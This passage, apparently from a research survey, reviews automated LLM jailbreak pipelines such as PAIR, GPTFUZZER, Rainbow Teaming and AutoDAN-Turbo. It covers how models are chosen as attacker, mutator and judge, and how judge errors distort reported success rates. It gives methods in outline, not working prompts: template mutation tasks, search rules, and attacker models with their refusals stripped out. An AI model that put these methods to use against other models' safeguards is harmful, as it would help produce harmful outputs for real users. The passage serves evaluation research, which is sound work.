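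A pipeline that keeps the same attacker for years will achieve lower and lower success rates as targets improve, even if a more capable attacker could still jailbreak them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

An exam score measures general ability, though, and special training can also produce a good attacker. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned the task through reinforcement learning and succeeded against much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method might miss such cases, but add that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones.

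### Reasoning models as attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used closed models only as targets, so their study offers no evidence on closed models as attackers. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested two closed and two open-weight models as attackers. All four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each attacker received one set of instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets for each of 70 harmful requests, with no search program controlling it. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 rated every reply from 0 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. Of these judges, Grok 3 was also a target, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was both a target and an attacker.

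| Attacker | Weights | Requests with a success | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 90.0% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Closed (hosted) | 87.1% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed (hosted) | 71.4% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 12.9% | 0.55 |

These success rates are not comparable with those from PAIR or TAP. They correspond to 63, 61, 50 and 9 of the 70 requests, so a request apparently counts as a success if any of the nine targets complied. Hagendorff and colleagues also report an overall rate of 97.14%, which pools the four attackers too, so only two requests failed with every attacker on every target. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, the rate across all four attackers was 2.86%.

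The comparison among attackers is still informative because all four had the same instructions, targets and requests. The best and worst attackers were both open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1's small lead over the hosted Grok 3 Mini is well within the margin of error, and Grok 3 Mini had the higher average harm score.

That average depends on what the attacker did after a success. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped, in some cases because it identified the reply as harmful and refused to continue. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to stop, whereas Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more. When the attacker refused to continue, the average score fell, but the success rate was unaffected because it requires only one harmful reply.

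Qwen3 failed for a different reason. It often told the target what it was planning, and it sometimes confused the two roles and tried to prevent a jailbreak. It is newer and larger than the Qwen2.5 models that Panfilov and colleagues used successfully as attackers, so it probably did not fail for lack of general capability. Safety training may have contributed to the confusion, but Hagendorff and colleagues did not test a version without it. An attacker also seems to need the ability to follow its assigned role, which exam scores do not measure.

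### Whether refusal or capability is the limit

Judged by success rate, a hosted model can now replace an open one as attacker. GPT-4 was by far the best of the four attackers in JailTrickBench, Gemini Pro matched the best open attackers in AutoDAN-Turbo, and Grok 3 Mini came close to DeepSeek-R1. The main evidence against hosted attackers is the PAIR result for GPT-3.5, an early model that had less help producing the required format. However, these hosted attackers all date from 2025 or earlier, and one provider's model being willing to act as attacker is only weak evidence that another provider's will be.

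Researchers can remove refusal from open-weight attackers, as Panfilov and colleagues did with 22 models. The remaining limit is capability, which probably matters more each year as targets improve. A 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 was a reasonable attacker against the targets of its time, but its capability gap with current targets would be so large that the fitted curve predicts very low success.

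With a hosted attacker, researchers have to accept whatever refusals the provider has trained into it. The experiments with hosted attackers measure success rates, but not how much higher those rates would have been if the attacker had never refused. Panfilov and colleagues had both the original and modified versions of their open attacker models, but used the originals only as targets. Running both versions as attackers in the same pipeline would measure this difference directly for those models.

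## Which models are used as mutator

Mutation is easier for a model than attacking, because the mutator only has to rewrite one text at a time and the program specifies the kind of change.

GPTFUZZER uses its mutator for five tasks: writing a new template in a style similar to an existing one, combining two templates, and extending, shortening or rephrasing a template. Yu and colleagues used a language model because they expected the random edits that conventional fuzzers make to data to turn natural language into nonsense.

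The mutator must preserve the template's placeholder, where the program later inserts the harmful question, because a variant without it is useless. A template also consists largely of instructions, which the mutator has to edit without following. Yu and colleagues found that language models often struggled to insert new material within a template, so they settled for a simpler kind of extension.

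In the same paper, Yu and colleagues tested an earlier method, Masterkey, by having ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times with no feedback on how the rewrites performed. The five rewrites together worked on fewer than 20% of questions against the Llama 2 models. GPTFUZZER's five best templates, also written with ChatGPT, worked on around 80% of questions against the largest Llama 2 model. Both methods used the same model, which suggests that the improvement came from GPTFUZZER's search and the wider range of tasks it gave ChatGPT.

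### ChatGPT as mutator in GPTFUZZER

GPTFUZZER is the clearest early example of a pipeline that uses a hosted model to generate text. Yu and colleagues chose ChatGPT as the mutator to balance mutation quality against the computation required. They set the temperature to 1.0 so that repeating the same mutation on the same template would produce different variants. They name the June 2023 snapshot when they test ChatGPT as a judge, but don't specify a snapshot for the mutator.

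The project used over 300 million tokens in queries to ChatGPT, which was both the mutator and one of the targets. Yu and colleagues do not divide this total between the two roles, so the mutator's share is unclear.

How often GPTFUZZER calls its mutator depends on the experiment. When it looks for templates that work on many questions, it tries each new template with all 100 questions, so a budget of 50,000 target queries requires only about 500 mutations. When it works on one question at a time, each query needs its own mutation. PAIR likewise calls its attacker for every prompt it sends.

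The main ablation compares tasks rather than models. Yu and colleagues restricted the mutator to one task at a time and measured the share of 100 questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered:

| Tasks allowed | Best template | Best five templates |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 60% | 87% |
| Combining only | 47% | 72% |
| Extending only | 39% | 65% |
| Writing a new template only | 37% | 55% |
| Rephrasing only | 32% | 59% |
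| Shortening only | 23% | 49% |

The human-written templates had scored 20% and 47% on the same measures, so shortening alone hardly improved on them. Yu and colleagues suggest that combining did best because it can bring together the strengths of two templates. *PAPILLON* (2024), another fuzzing pipeline, also benefited from variety, with a success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo of 76% with one kind of rewriting and 86% with two.

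None of this shows how much the choice of mutator matters. Yu and colleagues compare candidate mutators in an appendix and explain there why they used ChatGPT throughout. *PAPILLON* includes a test of smaller mutators.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *PathSeeker*, compared five mutators, some hosted and some open-weight. They chose GPT-4o-mini, a small hosted model from OpenAI, for its performance, speed and cost. Yu and colleagues had chosen ChatGPT a year earlier for much the same reasons. GPT-4o-mini was also PathSeeker's main judge and one of its 13 targets.

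PathSeeker leaves even fewer choices to its mutator than GPTFUZZER does. One small model selects the next kind of rewriting for the template, another selects it for the harmful question, and the mutator carries out the rewriting. Both small models learn by trial and error from the target's replies.

### GPT-4 in AutoDAN and Mistral Large 2 in TURBOFUZZLLM

AutoDAN, a 2023 pipeline that preceded AutoDAN-Turbo, starts from handwritten prompts. A language model rewrites them, and a genetic algorithm keeps and recombines the best candidates over successive rounds. Samvelyan and colleagues note that AutoDAN needs access to the target's internals. In JailTrickBench, Xu and colleagues list GPT-4 as its mutator. If so, AutoDAN uses a hosted model to write variants even though its targets have to be open-weight, so a pipeline that attacks open-weight models may still depend on a hosted one.

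*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends GPTFUZZER and uses Mistral Large 2 as the mutator. Mistral AI released this 123-billion-parameter model in July 2024 and lets researchers download its weights. Goel and colleagues do not say why they chose the model or how they ran it. They work at Amazon Web Services, which sells access to the model, so they may have chosen it partly for convenience.

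The TURBOFUZZLLM paper also reports a rerun of GPTFUZZER with the same judge and the same mutator, Mistral Large 2, which makes the comparison between the two pipelines much fairer. Against GPT-4o, with 4,000 queries for 200 HarmBench requests, GPTFUZZER succeeded on 28% of the requests and TURBOFUZZLLM on 98%. The original version of GPTFUZZER, which used ChatGPT as its mutator, might have scored differently.

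TURBOFUZZLLM gives its mutator more demanding work than GPTFUZZER did. In one new task, the model has to infer how the program produced a successful variant and make a similar change to another template. This requires more reasoning than rephrasing does, and it may favour a large model. Removing the task lowered the success rate against GPT-4o from 98% to 61%.

However, two of the other additions insert fixed text and need no language model. Removing one lowered the success rate to 69%, and removing the other lowered it to 83%. Removing a rule that abandons a template early if it keeps failing caused the largest drop, to 31%. Mistral Large 2 was the mutator in all these tests, so they show what the tasks and search rules contribute, but not what the model does.

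### Llama 2 in Rainbow Teaming

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al.) keeps its prompts in a grid called an archive. It picks a destination cell before the mutator runs, partly because the mutator might otherwise miss whole categories. The mutator then rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style, using a few worked examples each time.

A mutator can also fail by changing too little. Samvelyan and colleagues measured the word overlap between each new prompt and its parent, and discarded the new one if the overlap was too high. This removed about 24% of the rewrites. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive filled up with near-copies of prompts that already worked. Similarity among the prompts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence of a good mutator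 when the aim is variety.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe both the mutator and the judge that compares replies as "an instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B model". They do not state whether this model had safety training. Meta released two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2: a base model and a chat model with extensive safety training. The chat model would fit the description, but Samvelyan and colleagues call it "Llama 2-chat 70B" when they use it for other jobs, such as writing safe refusals for training data. They use both names in adjacent sentences about a cybersecurity experiment, one for the mutator and the other for part of the judge.

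Samvelyan and colleagues may therefore have used a separate version, tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse. Many of them worked at Meta and could have had access to an unreleased model. The different wording could also just be imprecise. Anyone can download the chat model, but if the mutator was an internal version, outsiders could obtain only the base model and would have to tune it themselves. Either way, the team withheld the mutator's instructions to prevent misuse, so nobody else can reproduce the mutation step exactly.

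### The same Llama 2 model as attacker in PAIR

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran PAIR with Rainbow Teaming's mutator as the attacker, using the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. This is one of the few published cases of the same model in both roles. The target was apparently Llama-2-7B-chat. Two classifiers scored the results:

| Pipeline and generating model | Requests jailbroken, JailbreakBench classifier | Requests jailbroken, Llama Guard |
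|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mixtral as attacker | 4 | Not reported |
| PAIR, Llama 2 70B as attacker | 1 | 11 |
| Rainbow Teaming, Llama 2 70B as mutator | 7 | 41 |

The model did far better as a mutator than as an attacker, which fits the idea that mutation is the less demanding role. But Rainbow Teaming also gave it ten attack styles in advance, with handcrafted examples for each, while PAIR's attacker had to come up with most of its approach. The amount of searching probably differed too. PAIR produced 2,000 prompts from 20 streams per request, whereas Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 were the ones left in the archive when the search ended.

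The first two rows are consistent with Llama 2's weak results as an attacker in other studies, but a difference of three requests could easily be chance.

### Rainbow Teaming's preference judge

Rainbow Teaming limits the risk that a model used as both mutator and judge will favour its own writing, because the judge compares only the target's replies and is not given the prompts. The program repeats each comparison several times, swaps the order of the replies to cancel out any position bias, and uses the majority result. A typical round takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge.

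Samvelyan and colleagues compare replies instead of scoring them for two reasons. Earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

They tested this by replacing the comparisons with Llama Guard's estimate of how likely a reply was to be unsafe. The resulting prompts scored higher with Llama Guard than those found using comparisons, but lower with GPT-4. The search had evidently found prompts whose replies Llama Guard rated unsafe but GPT-4 did not. It also nearly stopped updating the archive once the scores approached their maximum, while the version with comparisons kept replacing prompts.

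### A much smaller mutator in RainbowPlus

In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) replaced the 70-billion-parameter mutator with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 3 billion parameters. They chose it for its "instruction-following capabilities and generative versatility" and did not mention its size as a reason.

Size probably still mattered in the choice of mutator. RainbowPlus keeps every sufficiently effective prompt in a cell instead of only the best one, and it generates 20 new candidates per round, so a run of 1,000 rounds needs about 20,000 rewrites. Its HarmBench experiments ran on a single Nvidia A40 GPU, which limited the open-weight targets to about 7 billion parameters.

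RainbowPlus achieved high success rates with a small mutator. On HarmBench requests, Dang and colleagues report an average of 81.1% over 12 targets, against 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. The comparison is only approximate because they took the AutoDAN-Turbo results for open-weight targets from earlier papers. RainbowPlus also did much better than Rainbow Teaming on four other targets, but it changed the archive and the judging as well as the mutator, so the mutator's effect is unclear.

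The two hosted targets were harder. RainbowPlus reached 29.0% against GPT-4o Mini and only 6.0% against GPT-4.1 Nano, where AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5%. Dang and colleagues suggest that RainbowPlus did poorly against GPT-4.1 Nano because it has no warm-up phase to build up material. A 3-billion-parameter mutator may also be too weak for better-defended targets. They did not test a larger one, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

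### Whether mutators can be hosted because they refuse less

The pipelines differ in how much harmful text the mutator has to handle:

| Pipeline | Mutator | Text the mutator rewrites | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | ChatGPT | Templates without the harmful question | Closed (hosted) |
| AutoDAN | GPT-4, according to JailTrickBench | Handwritten jailbreak prompts | Closed (hosted) |
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 70B, instruction-tuned | Complete harmful prompts | Open base model; tuned version uncertain |
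| PathSeeker | GPT-4o-mini | Templates and harmful questions | Closed (hosted) |
| TURBOFUZZLLM | Mistral Large 2 | Templates without the harmful question | Open |
| RainbowPlus | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Complete harmful prompts | Open |

Rewriting a template may trigger fewer refusals than writing an attack, which would explain why hosted models could serve as mutators before researchers commonly used them as attackers. GPTFUZZER fits this explanation because its program inserts the question only after ChatGPT has rewritten the template, so ChatGPT never receives a harmful request. A PAIR attacker, by contrast, receives the harmful request in its initial instructions. Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus also fit, since their mutators rewrite complete harmful prompts and come from open-weight model families.

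Avoiding refusals can't be the whole reason for using hosted models as mutators. In PathSeeker, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the harmful questions themselves, in ways meant to preserve their harmful meaning, and preferred it to the other candidates. The model's safety training evidently did not rule out this task. Hosted models have also worked as attackers, including GPT-4 in TEMPEST.

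Other explanations are at least as plausible. A hosted mutator is affordable when each mutation is reused across 100 questions, as in GPTFUZZER's larger experiments. Access to models and hardware may explain some of the open-weight choices. Rainbow Teaming came largely from Meta, which makes Llama, and the team behind RainbowPlus had modest hardware. With only six pipelines, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

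Samvelyan and colleagues and Goel and colleagues do not mention refusals by their mutators, even in their appendices, and neither do the main texts of GPTFUZZER and RainbowPlus. This is only weak evidence that refusals were rare, because a program can discard a refusal as a failed variant without recording why it failed. Goel and colleagues added markers to the mutator's output format to reduce the number of invalid variants, but they do not report how many variants had been invalid or how many of those were refusals.

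## Which models are used as judge, and how often they err

A judge's errors directly affect the published success rate, even though the target never reads what the judge writes. Among the early pipelines, TAP and the first version of PAIR used GPT-4 as the judge, while GPTFUZZER used a small classifier trained for the purpose. PAIR later switched to Llama Guard. AutoDAN-Turbo uses one model to score replies during the search and two others to score them afterwards.

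### GPT-4 in the first PAIR and in TAP

Chao and colleagues wanted a judge that could assess the meaning of a reply, because no list of phrases can define a jailbreak. They chose GPT-4 for the first version of PAIR because, in earlier research, its ratings of the general quality of chatbot answers had come closest to people's. This was only indirect evidence that GPT-4 could recognise harmful answers. GPT-4 received the request, the prompt and the reply, and rated the reply from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as a jailbreak.

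TAP also used GPT-4 as its judge, with the same threshold. Mehrotra and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own labels and found a false positive rate of 13% (harmless replies judged to be jailbreaks) and a false negative rate of 0%. False positives can only raise the measured success rate.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Human reviewers read all 464 replies to automated attacks that GPT-4o had called harmful and a random 100 that it had called benign. They found no jailbreaks among the 100, but disagreed with GPT-4o on some of the 464. Given the sample size, up to about 3% of the replies GPT-4o called benign could still be jailbreaks. GPT-4o also missed more jailbreaks when people carried out the attacks over several turns. The researchers therefore used it as a first filter for automated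 attacks and left the final decision to people.

### PAIR's change to Llama Guard

For the July 2024 revision of PAIR, Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 labelled pairs of prompts and replies. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo had the same instructions and threshold of 10. The other four were a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, a Llama model with instructions from the Trojan Detection Competition (TDC), the list of refusal phrases that came with GCG, and Llama Guard.

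| Judge | Agreement with human labels | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| TDC classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard even though GPT-4 agreed with people much more often. They wanted a judge that would rarely call a harmless reply a jailbreak, and one with open weights so that others could fully reproduce the experiments.

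They also describe Llama Guard's false positive rate as the lowest of the six, but in their own results BERT's was lower, at 4%, and GPT-4-Turbo tied with Llama Guard at 7%. The published rates fit a sample of 43 jailbroken and 57 harmless replies, so BERT wrongly flagged two harmless replies, Llama Guard four and GPT-4 nine. The two-reply difference between BERT and Llama Guard means little, and BERT missed about three-quarters of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard is still a defensible choice, because it missed the fewest jailbreaks of the three judges with a false positive rate of 7% or less.

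Llama Guard missed nearly half of the successful jailbreaks, perhaps partly because of what it is instructed to check. Its instructions tell it to look for unsafe content in any of seven categories, such as violence, criminal planning or self-harm. They don't tell it to check whether the reply fulfils the original request, which the GPT-4 judge receives separately. Llama Guard can therefore classify a reply as safe when it fulfils a request outside the seven categories.

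GPT-4-Turbo's errors are harder to explain, because it missed 51% of the jailbreaks under the same instructions that GPT-4 applied with a 7% miss rate. The strict threshold may be responsible, since GPT-4-Turbo would miss any jailbreak it scored 8 or 9, even if GPT-4 scored it 10. With a judge that scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, but only 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5. The threshold hardly mattered for another judge that scores from 0 to 10, because most of its scores were at the two ends of the scale. A paper that names "GPT-4" as its judge without giving the snapshot or the threshold therefore omits details that can substantially change the reported success rate.

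The list of refusal phrases did surprisingly well, with higher agreement than Llama Guard. But the list's false positive rate of 23% was the highest of the six, as expected from a method that counts any harmless answer without an apology as a jailbreak.

### The trained classifier in GPTFUZZER

In GPTFUZZER, the judge's verdict determines which new templates join the pool, so an error can affect many later rounds. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text model, on replies they had labelled. They compared it with four other judges on 1,540 labelled replies. RoBERTa was right on 96.2% of them and GPT-4 on 92.0%, or about 59 errors against 123. RoBERTa also took less time per verdict.

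However, RoBERTa had trained on data similar to the test replies, while GPT-4 had not. The test set was probably a held-out part of the training collection, since its 1,540 replies are exactly a fifth of the 7,700 that 77 human-written templates and 100 questions produce on one target. The comparison shows that a small classifier can do well on replies like the ones it learned from. It is weaker evidence about replies late in a search, when the mutator may have changed the handwritten templates a lot.

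### Separate judges in AutoDAN-Turbo

AutoDAN-Turbo uses Gemma-1.1-7B-it to judge responses during the attack. It scores the final results with the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for their benchmark, and with StrongREJECT, an automated grader from another benchmark. The StrongREJECT paper found that many supposed jailbreaks were "empty", meaning that the target didn't refuse but said little of any use.

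With this arrangement, a false alarm by Gemma can stop a search too early or add a useless strategy to the library, but it cannot by itself become a published success. Gemma's scores are also used mainly to compare attempts. Rating every reply two points too high would not change those comparisons, although it could make a search reach a fixed stopping score too early.

### From error rates to a success rate

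The effect of a judge's errors depends on how many replies are really jailbroken. If p is that share, then:

observed rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

A reported jailbreak rate includes the jailbreaks that the judge recognises and the harmless replies it wrongly counts as jailbreaks. If the true rate is 60%, the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured imply a reported rate of 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.16, or about 62%, with GPT-4 as judge. With Llama Guard judging the same replies, the reported rate would be 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.07, or about 35%.

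| True rate | Rate reported by GPT-4 | Rate reported by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 30% | 39% | 21% |
| 60% | 62% | 35% |
| 90% | 85% | 48% |

GPT-4's result at 60% is close partly by luck, because its false alarms happen to offset its misses. These errors cancel exactly when the true success rate p equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is about 70% for GPT-4 and 13% for Llama Guard. A judge overstates the success rate below that point and understates it above, so even a judge chosen for its low false-alarm rate overstates the success of a pipeline that almost never works.

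Comparisons between targets are more reliable, provided the judge makes errors at the same rate on each target. The order of the targets then stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink. A true difference of 20 points would appear as about 15 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 9 with Llama Guard.

These calculations treat the error rates as exact, but they are estimates. Llama Guard's false negative rate comes from 20 misses among 43 jailbreaks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 61%. If the true jailbreak rate were 60%, the reported rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 44%, even without counting uncertainty about false positives.

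### Why false positives accumulate during a search

The formula applies to replies that a judge scores once, so it can't directly describe PAIR's published success rates, which allow up to 90 attempts per request. Llama Guard's false negative rate of 47% would limit the measured success rate to 53% on a set of single replies, but PAIR recorded 88% against Vicuna with Llama Guard as judge.

Repetition explains the difference, because if a target is jailbroken several times, the judge needs to flag only one of those replies. Assuming independent errors, Llama Guard would miss five jailbroken replies in a row only about 2% of the time (0.47⁵). A miss mostly leads to extra queries. A false positive ends the search at once, so the program outputs a prompt that never worked and loses the chance to find a real jailbreak with the remaining budget. This is a strong argument for prioritizing a low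 false positive rate when choosing an in-loop judge, and a better one than Chao and colleagues' general preference for caution.

If a judge had a 7% false positive rate and its errors were independent, PAIR would record a false success on about 99.9% of requests within 90 tries, even against a target that never complied. PAIR scored zero against Claude 2.1, which rules out independent errors at that rate.

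The calculation is wrong because a false positive rate is an average over very different replies. Suppose a judge never misjudges a flat refusal but wrongly flags 70% of borderline replies, and one harmless reply in ten is borderline. Its false positive rate is then 7%. Suppose also that the borderline replies all come from one request in ten, and the target flatly refuses the other nine every time. The judge will report a false success on almost every request that gets borderline replies and on none of the others, so the error adds about 10 percentage points to the success rate, which is more than 7 but far less than 99.9.

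### The audit on 596 labelled replies

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four open-weight judges, the HarmBench classifier and three small general models. The general models received short instructions and answered yes or no. Gao tested the judges on 596 replies from the collection that Mazeika and colleagues had used to validate the HarmBench classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao took the majority verdict as correct.

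Gao reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really jailbroken, and recall is the share of jailbroken replies that the judge flags, or 1 − FNR. The published figures imply that about 270 of the 596 replies were jailbroken, which makes it possible to work out the other rates:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR | Share of replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
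| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

Human labellers marked 45% of the replies as jailbroken. The four judges' success rates for the same replies ranged from 3% to 53%, and the specialised classifier's was closest to the human figure. The two Qwen models have high precision, but only because they flag almost no replies.

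Gao recommends a dedicated classifier over a general model, but the evidence is limited. The HarmBench classifier had the advantage of being tested on its own validation set. The general models were small, and Gao did not adjust their instructions, so poor instructions may explain some of their misses. Gao tested no hosted models, so the results don't show how often GPT-4 errs as a judge.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports better results for small general models. It compares four judges with human labels using kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model, scored 0.94, slightly ahead of the specialised Llama-Guard-3-8B at 0.90. Llama Guard was tested on 97 replies and matched the human labels on 94.8% of them. All five of its errors were false positives.

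### The same judge in different studies

A judge's error rates also change from one set of replies to another, sometimes drastically. Wan and colleagues compared their eight automated judges with human labels on 1,040 replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3 targets under GCG. People found only 48 jailbreaks among them. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of these and added 6 false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 missed 3 and added 20. Converted into rates, the results conflict with those from other studies:

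| Judge | Study | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chao and colleagues | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | Mehrotra and colleagues | 13% | 0% |
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 16% | 3% |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 0.6% | 44% |
| Llama Guard, original version | Chao and colleagues | 7% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 2% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier seems lenient in Gao's audit and strict in the one by Wan and colleagues, although it was the same model in both. The two studies used different replies, and their human labellers may also have applied different standards to partial answers. Llama Guard's improvement may come partly from the newer version. The figures for GPT-4 are fairly consistent, but two small studies are limited evidence.

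All eight judges in the study by Wan and colleagues agreed on most replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real jailbreaks. High overall agreement is therefore easy to reach when most replies are refusals, and it is weak evidence of how judges handle the cases that determine the success rate.

Changing the style of the target's output can also raise a judge's false negative rate, by as much as 0.24 on the same data in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). Gao added one refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies that the judges had correctly flagged and left the rest unchanged. The general models then reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, and the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. A target that habitually apologises before it complies could therefore look considerably safer than it is when a general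 model is the judge.

Judge error rates also vary with the subject of the request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combines three evaluators and checks them against 600 human labels, mostly on replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The combination had a false positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber, so a target could appear safer in biology just because the judge detects fewer of the successful jailbreaks there.

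Commercial and open-source vulnerability scanners, which run such tests on deployed systems, also report success rates that depend on the evaluator, according to *When Scanners Lie* (2026). Replacing the evaluators that disagreed most and adding a verification step raised the scanners' reliability from 72% to 89%.

### Judges close to chance on flagged replies

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attack methods, including PAIR and GCG, against four open-weight targets on 100 HarmBench requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the replies. They then tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of attack and target.

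Random guessing would be right half the time on that subset. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave to requests with no jailbreak, and on 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Schwinn and colleagues give the average accuracy of all the judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold didn't help much. Neither did combining judges, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

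These figures cover only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, because Schwinn and colleagues wanted to limit the amount of human labeling. This filter removed nearly all the plain refusals, which judges classify easily, and left replies that were either harmful or had already misled one judge. Other judges with similar weaknesses would struggle on such a set, so the figures don't show that judges do no better than chance on arbitrary replies. They also don't cover jailbreaks that StrongREJECT missed.

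The dataset contains 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong categories), so only about 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful by human judgement. A pipeline that stopped at the first flag would often have stopped at a harmless reply.

The effect is largest for Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of one prompt and keeps any reply that the judge flags. In the example Schwinn and colleagues highlight, it had the highest success rate of all the methods before correction and the lowest afterwards. Its high uncorrected rate came largely from the many chances the judge had to be wrong. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request rather than stopping at the first, because each additional reply raises the chance that at least one is a real jailbreak.

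Schwinn and colleagues classify PAIR as a method that doesn't use the judge's feedback. That fits a version that scores the replies after the search, but the original algorithm sends the judge's verdict back to the attacker and uses it to decide when to stop. Their results may therefore understate how far PAIR can exploit a judge's mistakes.

### Whether multiplying by precision corrects the error

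Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successful jailbreaks the judge missed. In the example with a true rate of 60%, Llama Guard's reported rate is 35% and its precision is 92%. Multiplying the two gives 32%, which is further from the true rate than 35%.

Rearranging the error formula corrects for both kinds of error:

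p = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

For Llama Guard's 34.6%, the formula gives (0.346 − 0.07) / 0.46, or 60% again. It still requires error rates from replies like those being tested, and it applies to single replies, not to a search that stops early.

Precision carries over to other experiments even less well than the error rates do, because it depends on how many replies are jailbroken. The HarmBench classifier's precision of 83.5% comes from a collection in which 45% of replies were jailbroken. With the same error rates and only 5% jailbroken, its precision would be about 24%. Anyone who wants to use the correction has to label a sample from their own experiment, as Gao recommends.

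### Asking the same judge several times

At any temperature above zero, a judge may give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, tested whether this inflates success rates. They used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 to judge the results of PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N and Crescendo. They compared the usual rule, which counts an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, with a rule that requires ten harmful verdicts out of ten.

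The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every configuration. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. PAIR still ranked ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, ten verdicts gave exactly the same result as one, which shows that the drop came from randomness in the judge.

The paper concludes that the usual rule overstates success. Its experiment shows that some verdicts are unstable, but without human labels it can't show which were wrong. The stricter rule requires ten positive verdicts out of ten, and a judge that recognises a real jailbreak 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The rule therefore removes some false positives but also misses some real jailbreaks, in unknown proportions. A majority vote would treat the two errors more evenly.

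The sample was probably very small. The main text mentions 10 prompts and the appendix 1,000, but the requests supposedly come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. Nearly all the reported rates are even numbers, which would fit 10 prompts with five runs each. The effect went in the same direction in all 11 configurations, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Differences between whole runs of a pipeline add to this effect.

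Setting a judge's temperature to zero is an easy way to make its verdicts consistent. It doesn't improve accuracy, since a judge that misclassifies a reply will then misclassify it the same way every time.

### Using a benchmark's rubric with another judge

A benchmark usually supplies both a rubric, which defines what counts as harmful, and a scorer, the model that applies it. REPRO, a 2026 study, used benchmark rubrics without the benchmarks' own scorers. This keeps the definition of success but loses the validation, because the published error rates apply only to the model that was tested with the rubric. When GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo applied identical instructions in PAIR's test, one missed 3 of the 43 jailbreaks and the other missed 22.

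## What the pipelines cost to run

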